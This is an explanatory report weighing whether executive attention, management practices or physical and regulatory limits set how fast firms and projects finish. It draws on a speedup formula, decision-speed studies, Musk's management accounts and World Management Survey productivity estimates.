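# Is executive attention the binding constraint on how fast firms and projects move?

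## What it would mean for executive attention to be the constraint

Executive attention is the limited time and thought that people with authority over a whole firm or project can give to its problems. Scholars of organisations have long treated it as scarce. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* traces the idea to Herbert Simon's work of the 1940s and to the view of hierarchy that grew out of it, in which people at the top settle the broad questions so that everyone below has less to think about. Some founders, economists and AI forecasters now make the stronger claim that attention at the top determines how fast firms move, so AI able to supply unlimited good management would speed everything up.

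Suppose a firm had unlimited hours of excellent management, so that every question that reached a manager got a good answer within minutes. Everything else stayed the same, including its engineers, machines, suppliers, money and the permits it needed. The more executive attention had been holding the firm back, the sooner it would now finish its current work.

People who think executive attention sets the pace expect a project that gets more of it to finish far sooner, because most problems sit unsolved until one of a few capable people gets to them. Others think firms mainly lack sound management practices (routines for monitoring work, setting targets and handling people), and that a firm with good routines would get most of the benefit without extra executive hours. A third group expects the finish date to barely change, because physical work, regulation and keeping many people's work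 consistent would still take about as long.

### Binding constraints and the critical path

An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it, with everything else held fixed, would speed the outcome, while adding more of any other input would change little. This definition relies on marginal value, which is how much the outcome improves when someone adds one more unit of an input.

Development economists use the same idea to rank reforms. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) give each distortion in an economy a multiplier, λ, equal to the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. The distortion with the largest λ is the most binding constraint, even if other distortions are larger. They point out that abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing for growth if a lack of demand for investment is holding the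 economy back.

A chief executive's eighty-hour weeks and full inbox are good evidence that people want more of the executive's time than there is, but poor evidence that one more hour of it would make any project finish sooner.

Whether more executive attention would speed up a project depends on the project's critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines this as the path of longest duration through the project's sequence of activities, which determines the earliest date the project can finish. Activities off that path have float, meaning they can slip for a while without delaying the project. Say a new production line needs a machine that takes seven months to arrive and a permit that takes five. The permit has two months of float, so an executive who spends a week speeding it up saves no time on the project, while one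 who gets the machine a month earlier saves a month. Once the machine is due two months early, it arrives at the same time as the permit, and getting it even sooner doesn't help unless the permit also comes sooner. The value of an extra hour of an executive's time therefore depends on which activity it goes to, and can fall to zero partway through the project.

### Hours, judgement and authority

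"Attention" covers several things a firm might be short of. The management scholar William Ocasio, whom Jonaityte and Warglien quote, defined it as the "noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing of time and effort" by decision-makers. That definition includes both hours and judgement, since people can interpret a problem well or badly. Authority is separate from attention. *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual* (McManus, 2005), a guide for engineers from MIT's Lean Aerospace Initiative, lists a lack of "authority to proceed" as a cause of delay distinct from a lack of people or information.

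Shortages of hours, judgement and authority have different symptoms. When hours are short, people wait to see the boss. When judgement is short, answers may come promptly but be wrong, so people build the wrong thing. When authority is short, someone knows the right answer in January but has to wait until the board meets in March to act on it.

For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) interviewed the top teams of eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985 and timed one or two major decisions at each. Four firms took between six weeks and four months per decision, and the other four took between six and 18 months. She did not find that concentrating authority in a dominant chief executive made firms faster. At a slow firm she calls Alpha, the chief executive worked alone for almost a year on a single new-product option, and his entire team opposed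 it when he presented it. More hours might only have produced the rejected plan sooner. The fast teams reviewed current operating figures more often, weighed several options at once and relied on an experienced adviser. These practices involve both time and judgement, and eight firms in one industry are too few to separate the effects of the two.

The thought experiment has to grant all of this, at least inside the firm, because adding a thousand capable advisers with no power to sign would not shorten the queue for signatures. It grants no authority over outsiders, so regulators would still decide on their own schedule. And because it adds managerial hours (time spent directing, deciding and coordinating, at any level), a large speedup would not prove that the shortage was at the top, since the bottleneck might have been a manager four layers down.

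### Speed, productivity and size

This report is about elapsed time, whereas most research on management measures output per worker, total factor productivity (the output that measured labour, capital and materials do not account for), or the size a firm can reach.

Speed and productivity can move almost independently. Researchers who tracked engineering jobs at aerospace companies, rather than the engineers, found that a job sat idle 62% of the time, even though the engineers were busy. McManus reports that teams trying to remove those waits could typically identify cuts of 50–75% in a job's start-to-finish time, but savings of only 0–25% in engineering effort. Jobs would finish two to four times as fast, while output per engineering hour would rise by a third at most. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefits, since companies tended to pick their worst bottlenecks and some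 of the gains were only projected. Even so, an economist who measured only those offices' productivity would have missed most of the improvement.

A firm can also grow without finishing each project any faster. A firm with 20 projects under way that finishes ten a year takes two years over each. If better management lets it run 40 at once and finish 20 a year, it has doubled its output and probably its size, but each project still takes two years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how human effort scales in AI-assisted work, also distinguishes finishing a fixed task faster from getting through more routine tasks in the same time.

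So a productivity result tells us only a limited amount about speed. If labour was on the critical path and the firm kept the same people on the same job, a 20% rise in output per worker shortens the labour portion by a sixth. If the firm used the gain to employ fewer people, the completion date doesn't change. The speedup can also exceed the productivity gain, as the aerospace jobs show. Evidence on firm size is even more indirect. If a company stops growing once its founder can no longer oversee everything, that is some reason to think attention is scarce there, but it doesn't show how long any one project takes.

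Direct measurements of elapsed time in ordinary firms are scattered and seldom identify the cause of a delay. In a survey of 400 corporate recruiters by the advisory firm CEB, published in Fortune (2016), hiring a new employee took 63 days, up from 42 in 2010. The figure does not show whether the extra three weeks were spent waiting for busy executives, holding more interviews or waiting for candidates to decide.

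### How much faster: the speedup formula

Speedup means old elapsed time divided by new elapsed time. Let a project take time T, and let p be the share of T in which the project is waiting on managers and on nothing else. The remaining share, 1 − p, is everything the managers' response time does not affect. Now make the managers s times faster. The waiting shrinks from pT to pT/s, the rest stays at (1 − p)T, and dividing the old total by the new one gives

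S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit the last term vanishes, and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

A project that lasts 24 months and spends six of them waiting for decisions has a p of 25%. If managers respond twice as fast, the project takes 21 months. If they respond instantly, it takes 18, so faster decisions can speed it up by a factor of at most 24/18, or 1.33.

| Share of time waiting on managers (p) | Speedup if waits become ten times shorter | Speedup if waits vanish | A 24-month project then takes |
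|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 21.6 months |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 18 months |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 | 12 months |
| 75% | 3.08 | 4 | 6 months |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 | 2.4 months |

A tenfold speedup requires p to be at least 90%, and if p is exactly 90%, the waits must disappear entirely. In the 24-month project, managers would have to be the sole cause of delay for at least 21.6 months. Any forecast that unlimited AI management alone will make firms ten times faster depends on p being at least 90%, even if the forecaster doesn't say so.

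Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result on how much a program gains when many processors share part of its work. Writers on AI usually apply it the other way round, with execution as the part that gets faster. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, considers AI that writes chip-design code 20 times faster, where writing the code takes 20% of a design cycle; the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1.235, and even infinitely fast code-writing would give only 1.25. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general version, in which every part of a job has its own share of the original time, w, and its own speedup:

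S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Faster execution increases the gain from removing decision delays. If the 18 months of execution in the example became three times faster and the decisions did not, the project would take 12 months, half of it spent waiting. Removing the waits would then double the project's speed, whereas before it would have increased it by a third. The value of p therefore applies to a project at a given moment, and it rises as other work gets faster.

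Both versions assume that steps run one after another and that no step can replace another. Economists relax the second assumption with a number called the elasticity of substitution, but the first is the more immediate problem. Wang notes that speeding up a step may save no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review. Suppose a certification programme runs alongside the main work for 20 months and never needs a decision from the firm. Even if managers made every decision instantly, the 24-month project would still take 20 months, a speedup of 1.2.

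### Why the waiting share is hard to observe

The first difficulty in estimating p is deciding when to start timing. *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision* (Hickson, 1986) drew on interviews about 150 strategic decisions in public and private organisations. They took from a month to four years, usually about 12 months, and Hickson concluded that it is virtually impossible to define where the process begins and ends. Eisenhardt adopted a workable rule that starts the clock at the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, and stops it at a commitment to act. This rule leaves out the months in which a problem existed but no executive had noticed it, although noticing is the first item in Ocasio's definition of attention.

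Waits also overlap. If the project in the example was also waiting for steel during two of its six months of waiting for decisions, faster decisions would save only four months, and p would be 17% rather than 25%. An employee who says the boss held things up may well be right but still overstate how much time a faster boss would have saved.

Rework, however, raises the estimate. A manager who quickly makes a bad decision causes no wait, but people later have to redo the work, and they book those hours as production. If three of the 18 months of execution went on redoing work after poor decisions, then excellent management could remove nine months in all, and the ceiling would rise from 1.33 to 1.6. Rework can take up a lot of time. In one drawing-release process that McManus describes, 66% of released drawings had defects that required rework before a reorganisation, and fewer than 3% did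 afterwards. But timesheets don't show whether a drawing was redone because an engineer made a mistake or because a manager changed his mind.

Better management would also remove some delays in which nobody is waiting for a manager. McManus mentions a training simulation of a typical engineering office in which jobs stood idle more than half the time purely because they queued between unsynchronised tasks. Someone actively managing the flow of work would have shortened those queues. Whether to count that time in p is close to the central point of disagreement between those who stress executive hours and those who stress management practices.

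Drug development, where companies record dates with unusual care, shows how these difficulties combine. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development examined drugs and biologics approved between 2008 and 2018, excluding those that had expedited review. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) reports that 82% of the programmes had a gap between the end of mid-stage (Phase II) trials and the start of the large final ones (Phase III). The gap averaged 17 months, rising from a mean of 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 in the second. Aitken's *Evolution of drug development* (2024) found that gaps between phases also grew between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, while the trials themselves became shorter.

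Slow executive decisions explain some of the 17 months in which no pivotal trial is running. Industry executives whom the Tufts group interviewed blamed a failure to build internal consensus around key decisions. They also blamed incomplete Phase II data, slow exchanges with regulators, which one company put at four to five months, and a failure to plan ahead for manufacturing, where scaling up a complex formulation can take months or years. These causes overlap, and one contributes to another. For example, a company that had thought about manufacturing a year earlier might not have been waiting for it. The interviews give no breakdown of the 17 months by cause, so the figure is only an upper limit on the waiting that faster decisions could remove from that gap.

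## The case that attention at the top sets the pace

Someone who thinks executive attention is the constraint would see the 17-month gap between drug trials as time spent waiting for a few people's time. In the strongest form of this view, machines, permits and chemistry all take time, but firms lose much more time waiting for someone capable of solving a problem to look at it.

### Why the bottleneck might be at the top

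Herbert Simon argued that a person can follow only some of the consequences of an action and consider only some of the alternatives, so organisations have to narrow down what each decision-maker looks at. More information can make this harder because, as Simon wrote in 1971, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Dessein's paper on coordination inside firms). *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the talk the line comes from, summarises his advice as listening and thinking more and talking less. By that standard, an AI system would relieve the shortage of attention by reading ten reports for the chief executive and passing on a single question, but would worsen it by writing ten more.

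Simon also called attention "the chief bottleneck in organizational activity" and thought the bottleneck grew narrower towards the top, according to Thinkers50's *Leaders know what matters*. Lower down, a firm can divide problems among more people. That is harder at the top, where much of the job is to keep decisions consistent with one another. Two chief executives who divided the problems between them would need some of the time they saved to coordinate their decisions.

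Economists have modeled a similar idea. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a line of work that Luis Garicano began in 2000, in which everyone has the same amount of time but some people know more than others. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the harder ones up to someone more knowledgeable. The hierarchy exists to keep easy problems away from experts. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

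Such a firm could end up waiting on one person. Suppose 1,000 employees each meet one problem a week and solve 98% of them without help. The other 20 problems go to the chief executive, who spends two hours on each, for a 40-hour week. If the business gets slightly harder and employees can solve only 97%, 30 problems reach the executive each week and the backlog grows by ten a week. Doubling the executive's hours would stop the growth, but so would training employees to solve 98% again, as people who stress management practices would recommend.

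Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, turned Simon's ideas into a general theory of why firms behave as they do. He argued that decision-makers act on the issues they focus on, that their focus depends on the situation they are in, and that a firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which issues reach which people. A problem that is on nobody's meeting agenda gets no attention, even if the executives have a free afternoon.

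This theory supports the strong claim less than its name suggests. It explains what firms do rather than how long they take, and it treats attention as spread throughout the firm rather than concentrated in a few people. Ocasio quotes Simon's observation that major decisions at one organisation "evolved through the interactions of many decisions" by individuals and committees, with no single officer making them. Ocasio also notes that practice reduces the attention a task needs, as when an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. This implies that a shortage of attention should delay unfamiliar problems much more than routine ones.

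### Why a firm cannot simply hire more executives

Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) explains why a firm short of good executives can't quickly fix the shortage by hiring more. A firm needs managers to plan an expansion and then run it. They must know the firm's people and methods and have worked together, and the firm can't buy that experience on the labour market. Newcomers gain it by working alongside the existing managers, which takes up the existing managers' time. Those managers also have a business to run, so the time they have left limits how much the firm can expand in a given period. Once the newcomers have settled in and the new operations have become routine, the firm has more managers who have both the experience and time to spare, and it can expand again.

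Suppose a firm has ten experienced managers who spend 80% of their time on the existing business. That leaves two manager-years a year to spare. If training each new manager takes a quarter of a manager-year and planning their work takes another quarter, the firm can add four managers a year. If it hires eight, it has to skimp on the training, the planning or the existing business.

Penrose's limit applies to how fast a firm grows, and it depends on a team of managers rather than one exceptional leader. Growth and project speed are different, but they are closely related when the project is itself an expansion, such as opening a first factory abroad, which a company can't do until it has someone who can run it.

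Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management writer, reached a similar view through his work on factories. In his theory of constraints, managers find the bottleneck in a process, get as much as possible out of it, fit everything else around it, then add capacity and look for the next one. Goldratt came to regard management attention as the ultimate constraint. A firm can usually buy another machine, but managers have to find and deal with each new bottleneck, and they can handle only a few at once. This is a reason to have fewer projects open at a time, but not a way to estimate how much sooner they would finish.

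### Musk's reviews and the switch to steel

Elon Musk manages his companies much as Goldratt recommends. In February 2026 he explained how to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on Collison's show *Cheeky Pint*. When Collison asked which part of his methods doesn't scale, Musk, whose companies employ about 200,000 people, answered "Me." He can't look into everything, so he works on whatever is holding a company back, which he calls "the limiting factor". The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, has no regular meetings with him because it is doing well. He reviews Tesla's AI5 chip every Tuesday and Saturday, usually for two or three hours.

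At his engineering reviews, which are mostly weekly, Musk hears from the people who report to his direct reports. Each gives an unprepared update, which he compares with their last one to judge whether they are converging on a solution. These meetings address several of the things that can delay a decision, because problems reach him within days, nobody in between can play them down first, and he has the authority to act immediately.

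Musk's best example is Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. The company first planned to build it from carbon fibre, which at room temperature is much lighter than steel of the same strength. Carbon fibre has to cure in a pressurised oven to reach full strength, and the oven would have had to be bigger than the rocket. Engineers were struggling to make even a small barrel section without wrinkles. Musk says he suggested steel because, at that rate, they would never reach Mars.

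Musk knew that the early Atlas rockets had used thin steel tanks. Starship's methane and oxygen are so cold that they chill nearly the whole structure, and at those temperatures some stainless steels roughly match carbon fibre's strength for their weight. Steel also withstands about twice the heat, so the heat shield could be about half as heavy on the side facing the heat, and the other side needed none. By his account, the steel rocket was lighter than a carbon-fibre one would have been, and steel costs about a fiftieth as much and can be welded outdoors.

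The switch to steel is a strong example of what one executive can do in a short time, but it's less clear which of Musk's resources the project had been short of. The properties of cold steel were already known, so SpaceX's engineers may have lacked only the authority, or the nerve, to reopen a settled question. When Patel asked why Musk had to make the decision, Musk again pointed to how slow progress had been. He also said it was "dumb" not to have started with steel. More of his time would have helped earlier only if he had spent it questioning the original plan. Nobody knows how long the carbon-fibre rocket would have taken, so nobody can calculate the speedup.

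Musk's account of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives less support to the idea that a shortage of executives' hours slows projects. Collison said the team had gone slowly for a few years before Musk intervened, and asked why he hadn't acted earlier. Musk replied that he holds detailed weekly reviews and takes drastic action only when he concludes that a project will otherwise fail, which he concluded about Starlink in 2018. If he was reviewing Starlink in the same way during those years, the delay came from how long he took to reach that conclusion.

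He also conceded that "physics will limit how fast you can do certain things", including how fast a factory can increase its output. His main example was electricity for data centres. He said gas turbine makers have sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. A buyer could get all the other parts 12 to 18 months sooner, so those parts have that much float.

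Musk's response is that SpaceX and Tesla will probably have to make the blades themselves. This may be the most persuasive version of the case for executive attention. The blades are the binding constraint, but it takes an executive to notice this and commit the money to a foundry, and a less attentive one might simply join the queue. With Musk's attention, the work can start sooner and perhaps follow a shorter route, but the companies would still need time to build the foundry, learn to cast blades and produce them.

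### Founder mode

Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, popularised a name for this style of management in his essay *Founder Mode* (2024). He wrote it in response to a talk by Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, who had followed the usual advice to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs, and thought the results were disastrous. Graham argued that founders lose something when they deal with their company only through their direct reports. He expected meetings that skip a level to become normal, and he cited Steve Jobs's retreats for the 100 people Jobs considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

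Graham accepted that nobody can run 2,000 people the way they ran 20. He also predicted that some founders would use the idea as an excuse not to delegate, and critics quickly made the same complaint. They added that people hear about hands-on founders whose companies thrived but seldom about those who drove away good staff and failed. Graham couldn't answer this objection because he offered examples rather than a comparison, and it applies to Musk's stories too.

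Founder mode is also hard to reconcile with the claim that hours are scarce, because every decision a founder takes back from a manager lengthens the founder's own queue. Taking decisions back makes sense only if the founder's judgement is enough better than the manager's to justify the delay. Advocates of founder mode are therefore mostly claiming that good judgement is scarce. If they are right, an AI adviser with unlimited time but ordinary judgement wouldn't help much.

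### Copying the executive

AI might remove the trade-off between a founder's judgement and a founder's time. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel (2025) imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of the AI could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for it, because a single strategic insight might be worth billions.

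Copying would avoid Penrose's limit, since a copy would already know the firm and its people. It would also ease Simon's problem at the top, because thousands of copies with the same aims and knowledge could work in parallel without contradicting one another much. Patel adds that the copies, unlike human managers, would have no private interests to pursue at the firm's expense.

He gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work, and he points out some difficulties. A firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good, and a very large one may drift away from market demand. Shareholders would also know far less than the AI managers working for them. Copying an executive also copies their preferences. If the original prefers carbon fibre, 30,000 copies will too, and the firm will have fewer people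 likely to suggest steel.

Economists have tried to say more exactly what abundant talent would change. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom was OpenAI's chief economist when they published, suggest that genius-level labour may long have been a major bottleneck in the economy. They write output as

Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I)

where K is capital, L is labour, I is intelligence supplied by AI, and A is total factor productivity. Intelligence can therefore raise output directly, as an input, or indirectly, by generating ideas that make every other input more productive. But they also consider the case in which it becomes so plentiful that one more unit is worth almost nothing, and they expect the limits on production to move to whatever AI influences least. Talent could be a severe bottleneck today and still yield a modest speedup once there is plenty of it.

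They also describe a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI joins one of Garicano's hierarchies. In that model, AI that can only help people solve problems adds less to total output than AI that can carry out projects itself. Unlimited excellent advice is closer to the first kind, so it would presumably achieve less than Patel's firm, where AI also does all the work.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, look at when control should move to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Ownership of the cafés affects how much each manager gains from working hard, and so how hard she works. Let λ be the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the return to a manager's effort, and let α be the share of that return, before any gain from coordination, that she could earn without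 headquarters. The terms in her incentives that differ between the two arrangements are λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Multiplying both by six shows that her incentives are stronger under central ownership when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has stronger incentives when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If a manager could earn 20% of the return alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 1.6.

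That result assumes headquarters can use what the managers know. When managers can't pass on their knowledge of the neighbourhood, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that local ownership is better. They argue that AI will favour headquarters by recording such knowledge and processing far more of it than a human executive could, which would make firms larger and local managers less independent. Their model measures the value a firm creates but not how long decisions take, so headquarters might make better decisions than the café managers without making them any sooner.

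### What studies of decision speed found

Eisenhardt's study of eight microcomputer firms offers more direct evidence on speed. Strategic decisions took an average of 14 months at the slow firms, five times the 2.8 months at the fast ones. If each firm then needed 12 months to develop the product it had decided on, the fast firm would launch after 14.8 months and the slow one after 26. Quick decisions alone would make the fast firm about 1.8 times as fast.

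A shortage of the boss's time accounts for only part of this gap. It fits Alpha, whose chief executive worked alone on the new product while handling his other duties. But it doesn't fit Presidential, where the top team debated a product for a year in search of consensus and decided only after several opponents had left the firm. The chief executive there had the authority to end the argument but didn't use it. The fast teams also tried to agree, but when they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the relevant vice president.

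The fast teams spent a lot of executive time on monitoring. They averaged 2.5 scheduled operations meetings a week, and at Triumph the Monday meeting alone lasted four hours. Triumph took six weeks to settle on a new strategy, choose a product and redo the whole firm's budget. Omicron, which had no numerical targets, took a year to decide that it needed a new strategy and six more months to choose one. Like Musk's weekly reviews, Triumph's meetings meant executives already knew the facts when a big decision came up.

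Omicron later replaced its chief executive, whose procrastination one vice president had blamed for the firm's troubles. The team agreed that his successor sped up decisions, and in the new chief executive's first year sales rose by 50% and the firm became profitable. He also made other changes, and Eisenhardt calls the evidence linking speed to performance tenuous. Still, the change of chief executive suggests that who is in charge can greatly affect how quickly a firm decides, even when the hours available are the same.

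*Pull the Plug or Take the Plunge*, a much larger study by Bakker and Shepherd, looked at where firms direct their attention. It followed 3,269 mineral exploration ventures in Australia from 2002 to 2011. A venture starts with prospecting, then enters development, when the firm drills to estimate how much ore there is, and becomes a working mine if it succeeds. At each stage the firm can advance the venture or abandon it. Bakker and Shepherd expected firms that concentrated on early-stage ventures to build experience, procedures and confidence for early decisions, and to make other decisions more slowly.

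The measured effect is on the hazard rate, the chance that a pending decision is made in a given period. A higher rate means a quicker decision.

| Decision | Number of ventures | Average time taken | Change in hazard rate for a 1% stronger focus on early stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon while prospecting | 1,526 | 2.04 years | +2.05% |
| Advance from prospecting to development | 83 | 3.06 years | −2.99% |
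| Abandon during development | 132 | 1.89 years | −3.98% |
| Advance from development to mining | 74 | 1.72 years | −3.49% |

Firms that concentrated on early ventures gave up on bad prospects sooner but were slower at everything else. This is roughly what one would expect if attention is scarce, since a firm with plenty of it could concentrate on prospecting without neglecting development.

But Bakker and Shepherd never observed how executives spent their time. They inferred attention from the mix of ventures a firm owned, weighted by what each stage typically costs. A firm that owns mostly prospects may be slow to open mines because it lacks mining engineers, not because its executives are focused elsewhere. The times also include drilling and feasibility studies as well as any wait for a decision, and the figures for advancing a venture come from only 83 and 74 cases. If their explanation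 is right, though, extra hours alone wouldn't speed up the slow decisions. The firms would also need experience of developing mines, which someone would have to gain by developing them.

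## The case that good management practice is scarcer than executive hours

One group of economists thinks many firms lack the working routines that make up much of good management. Giving the chief executive more free time doesn't, in their view, supply those routines. Suppose a machine jams twice a week at each of two factories. At the first, operators log each jam on a board, a supervisor reviews the board every morning, and someone fixes the cause by Friday. At the second, nobody keeps count, and the jams continue until a late order brings the plant manager, and eventually the chief executive, to the factory floor. The second factory seems to need more of the chief executive's time, but it would need much less if it adopted the first factory's routines.

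Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, compare good management practices to a better machine, which lets almost any firm that adopts it get more output from the same labour and capital. Some of these practices were always a good idea, such as not promoting incompetent people. Others, such as lean manufacturing, had to be invented, and a few became worthwhile only when circumstances changed. Performance pay, for example, may be spreading again because software has made it easier to measure what each worker produces.

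Economists who study management trace their interest in it to Francis Walker, who ran the 1870 US census. *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014) quotes his description of well-run works, "where everything goes smoothly and swiftly forward to its end". Walker credited this speed to the "executive ability" of whoever was in charge. Later economists had to find out whether management routines matter too.

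### How the World Management Survey scores a firm

The World Management Survey measures how well organizations are managed. By 2021 it covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in over 35 countries, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021). An interviewer phones a plant manager, talks for about 45 minutes and scores 18 practices from 1 to 5. The questions cover how the plant monitors its work, sets targets, and hires, rewards and promotes people.

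To score performance tracking, the interviewer asks how the manager monitors production, what measures the plant uses, and what a visitor walking around could tell about how each person was doing. A plant scores 1 if its measures don't directly show whether the business is meeting its objectives and it tracks performance haphazardly, with some processes not tracked at all. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and keeps all staff informed through conversation, formal reports and visual displays.

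Managers and interviewers both know too little to bias the scores easily. The managers don't know they are being scored, and open questions make it hard to guess the "right" answer. The interviewers know only each firm's name, phone number and industry, and they have seldom heard of the firms, which have 50 to 5,000 employees. When a second person listened in and scored the same call, the two scores had a correlation of 0.887. When another interviewer spoke to a manager at another plant in the same firm, the correlation was 0.51, partly because the plants really differed and partly because the scores are noisy.

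The survey leaves out pricing, finance, innovation and decisions to open or close operations, because its designers didn't think they could say which choices were generally better. SpaceX's switch from carbon fibre to steel, for example, wouldn't have changed the company's score. The survey also doesn't record how executives spend their time, so it can show that practices matter but can't rule out that executive hours matter too.

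At the end of the call, interviewers asked managers to rate how well their own firm was run. Bloom and colleagues found no relationship between these ratings and labour productivity, although firms with higher survey scores did tend to be more productive. Many badly run firms apparently don't know they are badly run, so they would be slow to ask for good management even if the supply were unlimited.

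### How much of the productivity gap goes with management

To estimate how much management contributes to productivity differences, the economists assume that raising a firm's management score by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between firms) raises its total factor productivity by 10%. Greece's average score is 1.3 standard deviations below that of the United States, so catching up would raise Greek productivity by 13%. Greece's total productivity shortfall relative to the United States is 37.5%, so management accounts for about a third of it.

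The same method works within a country. In an average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets nearly twice as much output from its inputs as one at the 10th. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of management is 2.55 standard deviations. At 10% higher productivity per standard deviation, that comes to 28% of the productivity gap.

*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2017) uses a much larger sample, about 32,000 plants in the US Census Bureau's 2010 survey of factories. Firms had to answer 16 multiple-choice questions, and their answers gave each plant a score between 0 and 1. About 18% of plants scored at least 0.75, and 27% scored below 0.5. The newest cross-country figure comes from *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025), which uses interviews conducted up to 2021.

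| Comparison | Share of the productivity gap that goes with management |
|---|---|
| Other countries and the US, 2014 estimate | about 25% |
| Other countries and the US, 2016 estimate | 30% |
| Other countries and the US, 2025 estimate | 19% |
| High- and low-productivity US manufacturers, 2016 estimate | 28% |
| High- and low-productivity firms in other countries, 2016 estimate | 19% on average |
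| High- and low-productivity US manufacturers, Census survey | 18% |

The fall from 30% to 19% is partly due to a different way of averaging. The 2016 figure appears to be the average of the share of each country's productivity gap that management explains, which ranged from 6% in Zambia to 52% in France. The 2025 figure divides the average gap due to management, 11.7%, by the average total gap, 62%. This gives more weight to poor countries, where the total gap is very large and management explains little of it.

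Even the share due to management partly reflects how workers are distributed across firms. In the 2025 estimate, about a quarter of the management gap exists because other countries employ a smaller share of their workers in their better-managed firms, and no executive can fix that by running one firm better.

These effects are large for a single cause of productivity but modest as possible speedups. Taking a US plant from the 10th to the 90th percentile of management would raise its productivity by roughly a quarter. If all that gain shortened work on the critical path, a project would finish about 1.25 times as fast. The true speedup might be larger, since the aerospace offices McManus studied cut waiting time far more than they cut labour. But the surveys didn't measure how long projects took, so we can't tell from them how much larger it might be.

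### Why plants with the same boss differ

If management practices came entirely from the people at the top, plants with the same owner would score alike. Bloom and colleagues could check this with the Census survey because many of its plants belonged to firms with several others. They first had to separate real differences between plants from measurement error. The Census Bureau had mistakenly sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of these a second person filled in the form. Bloom and colleagues compared the two sets of answers and found that measurement error made up 45% of the variation in scores.

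Of the remaining variation among plants in multi-plant firms, 42% was between plants of the same firm. The share was about 10% in firms with two plants and 65% in firms with 150 or more. That difference could arise because chief executives can't attend to so many plants, but big firms also operate in more industries and places, where different practices may make sense. Once the researchers allowed for industry and location, the average within-firm share fell to 19%, and they could no longer distinguish the share in firms with ten plants from the share in firms with more than 150. So the survey offers little evidence that practices become more uneven because the boss is stretched over more plants.

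Better management practices are associated with higher productivity even among plants under the same top executives. Within a firm, a management practice score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 4% more output per worker, compared with about 8% when plants of different firms are included. Noise probably lowers the within-firm figure, but the gap also suggests that some of the apparent benefit of good practice comes from other things that a firm's plants share.

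Who runs a firm may also affect how well it is managed. Scur and colleagues cite research by Lemos and Scur, who found that when a family firm passes to a relative instead of a professional manager, its management score ends up almost a full standard deviation lower. At 10% of productivity per standard deviation, choosing the wrong successor could lower a firm's productivity by about a tenth. The relative may work just as many hours as a professional would, so this is evidence that the difference comes from who runs the firm and what they want from it, rather than how much time they have.

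### Why better practice takes years

The economists treat management practices as a form of capital. A plant builds up a stock of them by spending money and people's time on training, consultants or reorganising its work, and the stock wears away if the spending stops. If M is the stock, I is investment in it and δ is the share that wears away each year, then

Mₜ = (1 − δ)Mₜ₋₁ + Iₜ₋₁

Investment can't be negative, since a firm can sell a lathe but not its routines. Changing the stock also has a cost of its own, which stands for things like resistance from staff:

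adjustment cost = γ × M × (I/M)²

Because the annual cost rises with the square of the investment rate, a plant that invests twice as fast pays four times as much per year. If it finishes in half the time, it still pays twice as much in total.

In the 2025 version, Bloom and colleagues estimate the adjustment cost γ at 0.123 for management and 0.047 for machinery, so changing practices costs about 2.6 times as much as changing machines at the same rate. The estimates aren't very stable. In the 2016 version they were nearly equal, at 0.212 and 0.195. Practices also depreciated by 12.9% a year in that version, faster than the 10% assumed for machines, but the new estimate is 5.9%. A plant that stopped investing in management would lose half its stock of good practices in five years at the old rate and in 11 at the new one.

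In this model, extra executive hours are one resource a firm can put into investment. If a chief executive gains ten free hours on Monday, the plant still won't have a working system for tracking faults on Tuesday. The extra hours may bring little benefit until operators get used to recording faults and supervisors start acting on them.

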